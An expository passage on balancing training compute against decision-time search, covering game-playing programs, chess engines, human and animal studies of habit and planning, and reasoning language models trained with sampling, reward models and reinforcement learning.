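Designers can also miss the best balance by a fair margin without losing much strength. Under Jones's rate, an agent that trains twice or half as much as it should needs only about 30 percent more total compute to play equally well. Successful programs therefore needn't all be close to the same ratio.

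### How the rate varies

Later studies suggest that the rate depends on the game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style players on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. As in Hex, strength rose smoothly with training compute until play was nearly perfect, but more slowly. By the rating formula, a player with ten times its opponent's training compute has an expected score of about 78 percent in these two games, compared with about 95 percent in Hex.

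If search helped as much in Connect Four as it did in Hex, ten times as much training in Connect Four would replace only about three times as much search. This is an inference, because Neumann and Gros didn't measure a rate of exchange. They could not tell whether the difference from Jones's results in Hex comes from the games or from the networks. They kept the number of layers fixed, while Jones increased the number of layers and their width.

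More training compute can make a player worse if it goes into a larger network. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that strength in checkers and in Oware, an African board game, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games tend to end in a fairly small set of positions, which therefore appear very often in the training data. The larger networks evaluated these late positions better but got worse at early positions, which matter more for the result. All the players made 300 search steps per move, which was not enough to make up for the loss.

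The rate can also change with the amount of search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* compared its main network with copies about 13 times smaller, trained on the same program's games. With 850 searches per move, a small copy was as strong as the large network with 64. The two used about the same amount of arithmetic, so at that level network size and search were interchangeable. But another small copy with 100,000 searches per move was rated 2,873, slightly below the large network's 2,925 with 1,000. The margins of error overlap, but a hundred times as much search was barely enough to make up for a network 13 times smaller.

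A likely reason is that a short search and a larger network fix many of the same mistakes, such as overlooking an obvious reply. The mistakes that remain after a long search mostly come from positions that the small network evaluates wrongly even when the search reaches them. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which persisted at 10 million visits per move, is an extreme case.

The rate of exchange also depends on whether one counts arithmetic or time. The small copy needed about a thirteenth of the arithmetic per position, but it completed only 186 searches in the time the large network took for 64, and at those settings it was still 166 points weaker. Graphics processors work most efficiently on large calculations, and this gives an advantage to designs with more preparation in each evaluation.

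Other estimates vary widely, with Brown's 100,000-fold figure for poker at the high end. At the low end, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on Jones and later work to estimate that ten times as much decision-time compute is often worth 3 to 10 times as much training. Jones's own figure works out to about 7. The poker estimate mostly describes adding search to a program that had none, and the chess ratings also rise by far the most when search is first added.

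### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

Chess engines offer a test of whether strong programs reach the same balance between intuition and search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on search. It examined over 100 million positions per second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), and judged them by rules that people had written. In a match against Stockfish that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points.

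Since then, Stockfish has moved toward more preparation. In 2020 it adopted a small neural network for scoring positions. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so Stockfish can reuse most of the previous calculation instead of starting again. This lets it examine many millions of positions per second on ordinary processors. Leela Chess Zero runs a much larger network on graphics processors and examines far fewer positions.

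Leela and Stockfish have been close in strength. In the 2020 finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Leela beat Stockfish 52.5 to 47.5, and then Stockfish beat Leela 53.5 to 46.5, a lead of about 24 Elo points. Stockfish also won the finals that followed through 2024, most of them against Leela.

Stockfish and Leela don't show that two opposite balances between preparation and search work equally well, because positions per second is a poor measure of decision-time compute. Both engines calculate for as long as the clock allows. They differ less in how much they compute per move than in how much computation goes into each evaluation. Stockfish makes a great many quick evaluations, while Leela makes far fewer that each take much more compute. Because they run on different kinds of processor, it isn't even clear which of them computes more.

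The similar strength of Stockfish and Leela is also weaker evidence than it looks. Stockfish's developers have trained its networks on data from Leela's games, so Stockfish's strength comes partly from Leela's searches. And the best engines may be so close to perfect play that very different designs get nearly the same results. In the 2018 match, 84 percent of the games were draws, and organizers of engine tournaments now choose unbalanced openings to avoid so many draws.

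The history of the two engines suggests that both extremes are poor choices for chess under a clock. Stockfish became stronger when it replaced its handwritten evaluation function with a learned network, even though the network slowed its search. Networks like Leela's are much weaker when they play without search. A broad range of designs between the extremes seems to have similar strength, as one would expect from the curves on Newell's chart.

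An optimum that holds for every agent would therefore have to be a condition, not a particular ratio of training to search. An agent with n decisions ahead of it should shift compute between the two until the rate of exchange is 1/n, meaning that one more unit of training saves 1/n units of search on each decision. The total saving is then one unit, which equals the training added, so moving compute in either direction gains nothing. The condition fails only at the ends of the range, where an agent has no search left to give up or no training worth doing. It applies to both a chess engine and a route planner, though their best balances can be completely different.

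## What studies of humans and animals show

Brains also have limited computing power, and they evolved without any theory of search. If they divide work between intuition and search as engineered hybrids do, and change that division when the time and effort each method takes change, then the balance would matter well beyond board games. Some researchers doubt that people have separate fast and slow methods of choosing, and others doubt that the brain weighs the time and effort each method takes.

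The best-known account in psychology is the *dual-process theory* that Evans and Stanovich defend, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Slow thinking has to correct this fast answer to 5 cents. The theory describes such mistakes well, but it has no formula for when the slow process will intervene, whereas research on habits has produced several.

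### Habits and goal-directed choice in rats

Two older theories explain why a rat presses a lever for food. Edward Thorndike thought reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, which makes the response a kind of amortized policy. Edward Tolman thought animals learn what their actions lead to. The two theories make different predictions about what happens when the food loses its value (Drummond and Niv, 2020).

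The *devaluation test* distinguishes actions chosen for their expected results from stored responses. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, experimenters make the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn from new presses that they lead to something it doesn't want. A rat that presses because it expects food it wants should now press less, while a rat that has only stored the response should press as much as before.

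After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want, which psychologists call *goal-directed* behavior. After extensive training they keep pressing, which psychologists define as a *habit*. The two also depend on different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, act from habit even after moderate training, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, deeper in the brain, stay goal-directed even after extensive training.

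The test shows that a rat uses knowledge of the outcome, but not that it searches when it decides. Mazes provide better evidence of search. At a junction, rats often pause and turn their heads from one path to the other before choosing. During these pauses, neurons that normally fire when the rat is in particular places can fire in the order they would if the rat were moving along the paths ahead. The pauses become much rarer after extensive training, as one would expect if a stored response had replaced the search.

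Habits of this kind are hard to produce in people in the laboratory. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that produced them by limiting the time people had to respond. One group practiced pressing four keys in response to four symbols for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. When people had to respond very quickly, the heavily trained group pressed the old keys more often than the other group. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did equally well, because people with enough time could override the old responses.

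### Two rules for choosing a method

An animal with both methods needs a way to choose between them. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the more certain method controls the action. The habit system's estimates are uncertain because its experience is limited. The planner makes better use of that experience, but its estimates are uncertain because it can't work through every consequence.

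Suppose, using invented numbers, that the habit system's typical error after n trials is 10/√n and the planner's is always 1. After 25 trials, the habit system's error is 2, so the planner controls the rat's choice. After 400 trials, it is 0.5, so the habit system does. If the food then loses its value while the rat is away from the lever, the habit system's estimate becomes wrong but no less certain, so the rat keeps pressing.

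This rule ignores the time that planning takes. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a rival rule that includes it. The animal plans only if

expected gain from knowing an action's true value > average reward per second × seconds spent planning

The right side of the rule is what the animal could have earned by acting from habit during the time spent thinking. The rule is close to Russell and Wefald's value of a computation. In both, thinking has value only if it might change the choice.

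Suppose planning takes 2 seconds and the animal usually earns 0.2 units of reward per second, so planning means giving up 0.4 units. In the table, the habit system has an uncertain estimate of lever A's value but a certain one of lever B's. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Lever A is worth | Lever B is worth | Expected gain from planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little training | 4 or 16, equally likely | 8 | 2 | Plan |
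| Long training | 9 or 11, equally likely | 8 | 0 | Act from habit |
| Long training, equally good levers | 9 or 11, equally likely | 10 | 0.5 | Plan |

In the first row, planning shows half the time that A is worth only 4, and switching to B then gains 4. In the second row, A is better whatever planning shows. The third row matches a finding that puzzled earlier researchers, which is that rats with two equally valuable options stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. The rule also explains why decisions take longer when there are more options, especially early in training, when the animal has reason to plan about each one.

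The main weakness of Keramati and colleagues' account is its assumption that planning reveals an action's exact value. They acknowledge that this can fail, for example when the task has just changed and the planner's world model is out of date.

### A task that separates the two methods

Most of the evidence in people comes from a two-stage task. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 volunteers each played 201 rounds of it. A player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and to a blue one 30 percent of the time, while B has the opposite odds. On either screen, the player chooses between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

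Researchers can tell two kinds of learner apart by what they do after the first choice leads to the less likely screen. Suppose a player chooses A, lands on blue and wins money. A model-free learner, which only stores how well its actions have turned out, will tend to choose A again. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of the odds of reaching each screen and tends to switch to B, because B usually leads to blue.

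| Screen reached | Money won? | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely one | Yes | Repeats first choice | Repeats first choice |
| Likely one | No | Switches | Switches |
| Unlikely one | Yes | Repeats first choice | Switches |
| Unlikely one | No | Switches | Repeats first choice |

These are tendencies, since both learners also take earlier rounds into account. For the model-based learner, suppose that the win raises the value of the best symbol on blue from 0.5 to 0.6, while the best on pink stays at 0.5. Then

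value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The volunteers did something in between. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the likely screen. Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that mixes the two strategies:

value used = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

The median volunteer had a w of 0.39, so the stored values got 61 percent of the weight. In the example, if the win also raised A's stored value from 0.5 to 0.6 and left B's at 0.5, the mixed values would be about 0.57 for A and 0.53 for B. A typical volunteer would therefore lean toward repeating A.

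Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based learning, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Neuroscientists had expected it to reflect only model-free learning. People may therefore use two strategies without having a separate brain system for each.

Other experiments changed the mixture by interfering with planning. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) reviews several. When people had to hold numbers in memory during a round, their choices showed almost no sign of planning. Magnetic pulses that disrupted activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also made people rely more on stored values.

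### Planning more when it pays

If people weigh the time and effort of planning against its benefits, they should plan more when good choices are worth more. But the original two-stage task can't test this, because planning hardly increases earnings in it. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) simulated players ranging from pure habit to pure planning and found that their earnings didn't depend systematically on how much they planned. Among 197 real players, planning and earnings weren't significantly correlated either.

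The researchers therefore designed a task in which planning increases reward. Each round starts with one of two pairs of options. In both pairs, one option always leads to the first of two places and the other to the second. A planner who finds a large reward can return to it from either pair, while a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately. Among 184 players, those who planned more earned more, with a correlation of 0.55.

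*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017) then varied the stakes. Before each round, players learned whether rewards would be normal or five times as large. Higher stakes made them plan more in the new task but not in the original one. People therefore seemed to have some sense of whether planning would help, rather than just trying harder whenever more money was involved.

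This is a problem for the 2005 rule, because multiplying every reward by five doesn't make either method more accurate. Kool and colleagues argue that Keramati's rule can't immediately explain the result either, because it also starts from uncertainty about stored values. That objection is weaker, since Keramati's rule would favor more planning if the stored values were scaled up to match the announced stakes. The expected gain from planning would then rise fivefold, while the reward lost by taking time to plan would stay about the same.

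Kool and colleagues propose that people learn the average reward from each method and subtract a fixed amount from the average for planning to account for its effort. This takes very little computation, so it avoids the regress of deciding how long to think about thinking.

Later results support the idea that people learn when to plan. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) gave 140 students a similar task with spaceships and planets. For the first 125 rounds, one group usually got a different pair of spaceships from the round before, which makes planning more useful. The other group usually got the same pair again. Both groups then played 125 identical rounds in which the pair changed half the time. In these rounds, the first group planned more, although nobody had told them about the earlier difference. The effect was modest, at 0.4 standard deviations.

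Habits seem adjustable too. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), people practiced a sequence of actions and then had to respond within 600 milliseconds. At least half of them apparently let the habit influence them more when it suited the current goal than when it conflicted with it. Monkeys also shift toward whichever of two ways of learning is more reliable, according to *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025). But the two ways were learning which object is rewarded and learning which movement is rewarded, so the study provides little evidence about planning.

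A simpler mechanism could explain part of this. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) suggests that people may become more inclined to repeat an action each time they take it in a given context. The brain would only have to strengthen one connection, and an observer might mistake the result for a judgment about whether planning is worth the effort. This could explain habits that grow with practice. It less easily explains the stakes experiment, where the stakes changed at random from round to round and people's planning changed with them.

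### When habit is really a misunderstanding

The apparent mixture of strategies in the two-stage task may arise partly because participants misunderstand the rules. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Hare and Feher da Silva recall that they had set out to study habits but got results that neither strategy could explain. They suspected this confusion, so they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about physical causes and effects. Almost all signs of model-free learning then disappeared, as they reported in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020).

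Hare and Feher da Silva simulated players who always planned but had the wrong idea of how the task worked. The standard analysis misclassified these players as a mixture of planners and habit learners. They also found evidence that many real participants misunderstand the task in important ways.

This makes the figure of 61 percent hard to trust as a measure of habit. But it doesn't show that people plan everything, since planning in this task takes only a small calculation about two options. The objection doesn't affect the evidence from overtrained rats, which doesn't depend on instructions, or Hardwick's experiment, where people made more of the old responses only when they were rushed. The newer tasks are also less exposed to it, since Held and colleagues used a story and had participants learn where each spaceship went before they started.

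### How planning and habit work together

Planning and habit can also help each other, which accounts that treat them as competitors leave out. Sutton's program Dyna (1990), an early example of planning in the background, uses a world model to generate imaginary experience from which a fast learner can train when otherwise idle.

People may do something similar. In experiments by Gershman, Markman and Otto in 2014, participants learned which of two first choices was better. Then, without making that choice again, they learned that the place their preferred option led to had become the worse of the two. Many switched options when they next faced the first choice. Fewer switched if they had done a distracting task during the later learning, but a short rest before the final choice restored the switching. If people had worked out the answer only when asked, the rest shouldn't have mattered much.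 Some behavior that looks like planning at the moment of decision may therefore result from earlier preparation.

Plans can also contain habits. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes a view in which a goal-directed choice sets off a sequence of practiced actions. For example, a person may decide to drive to the station and then change gears without thinking. This keeps explicit search short, because the planner compares a few routines instead of thousands of separate movements.

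### Skill, stored patterns and planning depth

Researchers study experts to see how years of preparation affect search. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players chess positions for five seconds and asked them to set up the pieces from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner, but lost this advantage when the pieces were placed randomly. Chase and Simon concluded that experts store familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", along with typical moves. On this theory, chess masters rely on recognition for much of what looks like deep thought.

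*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) found that experts look further ahead than beginners in a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game has about 10¹⁶ possible positions but is simple enough to model how an individual player chooses moves. The result suggests that stored patterns don't simply replace search, since experts would then need to look less far ahead than beginners.

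Their model scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as three pieces in a row with a free square next to them. It then searches ahead from the most promising moves, drops weak ones, and sometimes omits a feature at random. The researchers fitted the model to each player to estimate how far the player looked ahead, how often they overlooked features, and how good their feature weights were. The fitted model predicted about 41 percent of players' moves, far more than chance.

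Thirty people played for five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points on average. The table shows how van Opheusden and colleagues explain the gain.

| Change between first and fifth session | Effect on rating |
|---|---|
| Looking further ahead | +36 |
| Overlooking fewer features | +46 |
| Feature weights | −7 |

The rest of the gain is unexplained, and the margins of error are wide. Planning depth also rose among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on a phone app. Their feature weights, which had started out worse than those of the laboratory players, improved as well.

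Intuition and search depth can increase together because better intuition reduces the computation that search requires. Experts in the study were better at remembering exactly the features that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts recognize these features faster and can therefore evaluate more positions in the same time. Intuition can also narrow the search. A player who considers five moves at every step has to examine 125 sequences to look three moves ahead, while one who can safely ignore all but two moves at every step can look seven moves ahead by examining 128.

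The laboratory players moved faster in later sessions even though they planned more deeply, so looking further ahead doesn't have to take longer. Practice therefore reduced their decision-time compute, if time is a fair measure of it, and also let them search more deeply per second. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) fits this pattern. People reasoning about an unfamiliar game seem to rely on quick, shallow simulation, not the roughly five-move search of a model based on experienced players.

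The model estimates that most players plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report, although the model plans the later moves only loosely. The estimates are lower if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change, but they still rise with skill. In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they looked further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more features, so depth alone is an unreliable guide to how well someone plays.

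Fernand Gobet and Andrew Waters discuss the study in *Searching for answers* (2023). Gobet, a psychologist, has long argued that stored patterns guide search, which is consistent with experts searching deeper if patterns make the deeper search possible. Search may also improve the stored patterns. In *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* (2025), Schut, Russek and colleagues report that players who think longer learn more from their games, although this may be because keen players both think longer and learn faster. AlphaZero improves in much the same way when its network learns from its searches.

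### Thinking where it is worth most

*Resource-rational analysis* treats human thinking as a good use of limited time and mental effort. Researchers work out what the best strategy would be for someone with those limits, then compare it with what people do. They don't assume that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits, since a learned rule of thumb could lead to similar behavior. But if researchers can assume that thinking takes any amount of time or effort they like, they can make almost any behavior look rational.

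Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, reduced this risk by measuring how much a player's chance of winning falls as the clock runs down. They studied more than 12 million games from Lichess, where players lose if their clock runs out. They estimated the benefit of thinking about a position as the difference in the chance of winning between the move that the chess engine Stockfish ranks first after looking one move ahead and the best move it finds after looking 15 ahead. The benefit is zero if the two moves are the same.

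Players spent longer on positions where thinking was more valuable. They took about 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games, and about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games, when the benefit of thinking was 0.4 than when it was zero. Extra time rose less and less steeply as the benefit increased. The measured effect of losing time implies this pattern, because each further second does more harm as the clock gets low. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, but the difference was modest.

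A player can't know in advance what a search will find, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good. This estimate predicted thinking time better, even for positions where the deeper search confirmed the first choice. Given the measured downside of using time, players should speed up steadily as their time runs out, but they were slowest in the middle of the game. Players often know their opening moves beforehand, which probably explains some of the difference.

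*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) found similar flexibility in a puzzle about collecting gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles can be solved by going to the nearest gem each time, while others require planning up to eight gems ahead. People adjusted how far ahead they planned to suit the puzzle.

### How much one lineage can show

Rats, monkeys and people all seem to combine stored responses with some form of planning, but they are not three independent cases. They inherited the same basic brain structures, including the cortex and the striatum, from a common ancestor that lived less than 100 million years ago. If that ancestor already combined stored responses with planning, its descendants could have kept both whether or not this was the best design for them.

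More distantly related animals would be a better test. Some jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* look over a scene and then take a detour to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 500 million years ago and almost certainly couldn't plan a route. If the spiders compare possible routes before they set off, planning has evolved more than once. But they may follow a simpler rule, such as heading for whatever path appears connected to the prey.

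The brain's balance between intuition and search also reflects its hardware. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, but billions of neurons work at once. This favors stored responses, which can use many neurons in parallel, over long searches, where each step must wait for the last. Human planning also seems to depend on a small working memory. A computer with fast processors and a large memory has different limits, so an efficient program for it may search much more than a person does. It may also search much less, if it has had far more training than a person could get in a lifetime.

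Many animals probably survive without any explicit search. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet it finds food, avoids some harmful bacteria and learns from experience. Like the desert ant, it counts against the claim that every compute-bounded agent must balance intuition and search. The mammals support a narrower claim, limited to agents that have varied problems and time to think.

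## What reasoning language models show

Until 2024, people mostly used language models as amortized policies, which used about the same amount of computation for each word however hard the question was. Developers have since found several ways to let a model compute for longer before it answers. This is close to an experiment in adding search to an agent that already has a very good policy and faces questions on almost any subject.

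### Ways to spend compute on one answer

The most common method is to let the model write out more reasoning, so that its computation isn't limited to the fixed number of layers in one forward pass. The steps have to run one after another, so a long chain of reasoning takes a long time.

Another method is to draw many samples. A language model picks its words partly at random, so n requests give n different attempts, which can run in parallel. The next step is to choose among them. A vote takes the most common final answer. A checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, accepts or rejects each attempt. A *reward model*, a network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, can score the attempts, and taking the highest-scoring one is called best-of-n sampling.

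Tree search also works on text, with partial solutions in place of game positions. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at every step. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods repeatedly rewrite part of a finished answer and decide at random whether to keep each change, favoring changes that improve the answer's score. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that beam search took only a little longer than plain sampling, while MCMC methods took far longer.

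Developers can also run a team of agents that use tools and send each other messages. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, point out that the compute for a single answer depends mostly on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model writes, while an agent also uses tools, memory and retries, and must read each step's output as input to the next. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens in each of 100 steps and rereads all its earlier output each time, it writes 100,000 tokens but reads almost 5 million. Storing intermediate results can avoid much of the repeated computation.

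In September 2024 OpenAI reported how o1, its first reasoning model, performed on that year's AIME, a high school mathematics competition. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, solved 12 percent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. Taking a vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 percent. Training a model to reason at length therefore added much more than sampling it many times did.

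### What repeated attempts can gain

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call this figure pass@k. With a perfect checker, it is also the chance that the system returns a correct answer. The middle column below gives pass@k for a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time on every problem. The last column is for a model with the same average that succeeds 20 percent of the time on half the problems and never on the other half.

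| Attempts | Every problem at 10% | Half at 20%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |

An average success rate is not enough to predict what more samples will achieve, because extra samples can help only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

Taking a vote over more samples can make the final answer less accurate. If a model gives the right answer 10 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, then the more samples it draws, the more likely the vote is to produce the wrong answer. A checker that can recognize the right answer would need only one correct sample.

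### One reward model, used for search or for training

A reward model can direct a temporary search or permanently change the policy, as *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) notes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two uses with the same reward models and a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. For the search, they sampled n answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. To change the policy, they trained the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly.

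Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 90,000 pairs of answers, then optimized against these imperfect copies.

They measured how far each method moved the model's answers from where they started with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K. This is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling,

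K = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of K, they found that the true score followed

- best of n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In both cases the true score rises at first and then falls, because strong optimization increasingly finds answers that the reward model overrates. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling would peak at about 1,400 samples, and drawing more would lower the true score.

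Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did to get the same improvement. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also describes best-of-n as often outperforming reinforcement learning when the two are compared by this distance. But Gao and colleagues warn that the distance is a poor way to compare different methods. When they compared the two at equal scores from the imperfect reward model, the true-score curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

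The trained model also needs only one sample per question, so with enough questions it saves more compute than its training used. Search is better when the reward model changes often.

Neither method can get around the limits of the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

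where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. The formula fitted their experiments closely for both best-of-n sampling and a method that shifts the policy's probabilities. Since K is close to log n − 1 for large n, the number of samples worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to M. But the gain itself grows very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41 percent.

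Search and training can also alternate. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns to reproduce the best of its own n samples, and the process then repeats with the new model. If n is four and distillation is perfect, each sample from the new model matches the best of four from the original, so the best of four new samples is equivalent to the best of 16 original ones. After three rounds of training, a single sample would match the best of 64. AlphaZero uses much the same loop, with tree search instead of sampling.

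### Training a model to reason in writing

Reward models aren't necessary when a program can check the result. For example, it can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer, or run tests on code. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these *verifiable rewards* are one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

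DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several solutions to each problem. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The method then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two solutions out of eight are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the words of the correct solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. No one has to label the good steps, because a habit such as rechecking a calculation becomes more common if solutions that contain it are correct more often.

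DeepSeek first tried this on a base model, which had only learned to predict text. During training, its success rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent with one attempt per problem, and its solutions grew much longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the new reasoning behaviors as spontaneous, since nobody had programmed them.

This complicates the idea of a rate of exchange between training and search. In Hex, more training let a program search less and still play equally well. Here, training taught the model to make good use of a longer chain of reasoning, so decision-time compute became more valuable and the model used more of it.

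### New ability or more frequent success

Base models occasionally solve hard problems too. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to solve new problems, or it may only have made them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem, both before and after training.

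The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

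An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises that chance to 50 percent on 70 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 30. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 35 on average, up from 10. With 50 attempts at each, it solves 70, while the base model solves nearly all 100.

Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base models had solved. Of the 25 they checked from a set of school mathematics problems, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is almost impossible.

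They also found that the base models assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the trained models were using reasoning they could already produce before that training. A model that instead learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation from a stronger model can therefore teach a model solutions it would hardly ever find alone.

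Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, turned this comparison into a kind of exchange rate. They gave base models a range of sampling and search methods and looked for the number of attempts at which a base model matches a trained one. The result was roughly

base model's attempts = α × (trained model's attempts)^β

with β about 0.6 on a standard set of mathematics problems and about 1 on science questions and instruction-following. If α were 2 on the mathematics problems, the base model would need two attempts to match one by the trained model, but only about 11 to match 16. The advantage from training would shrink and then reverse as the number of attempts grew. With β at 1, it would stay in the same proportion.

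The formula predicted the trained models' success rates to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average across ten models. Sun and colleagues had fitted it for up to 16 attempts, and it was less accurate beyond that, with an average error of 12.5 points on AIME problems. They caution that the match is in behavior, and that a trained model need not carry out any such search internally. An MCMC method can also bring a base model close to a trained one without further training, but it answers questions slowly.

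### Replies from the edge of competence

The evidence that training adds ability comes from problems of the right difficulty. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each had seen. The models first learned from artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. Reinforcement learning then used problems from one of several ranges of operation counts, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

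On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the success rate with one attempt but not with 128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, improved the success rate with 128 attempts by up to 42 percent. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning on problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less.

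The formula for the advantage explains why a model learns so little from very hard problems. If all eight solutions in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average of zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt gets at least one correct solution in 57 percent of groups of eight. With a chance of one in 10,000, it gets one in fewer than 0.1 percent of groups.

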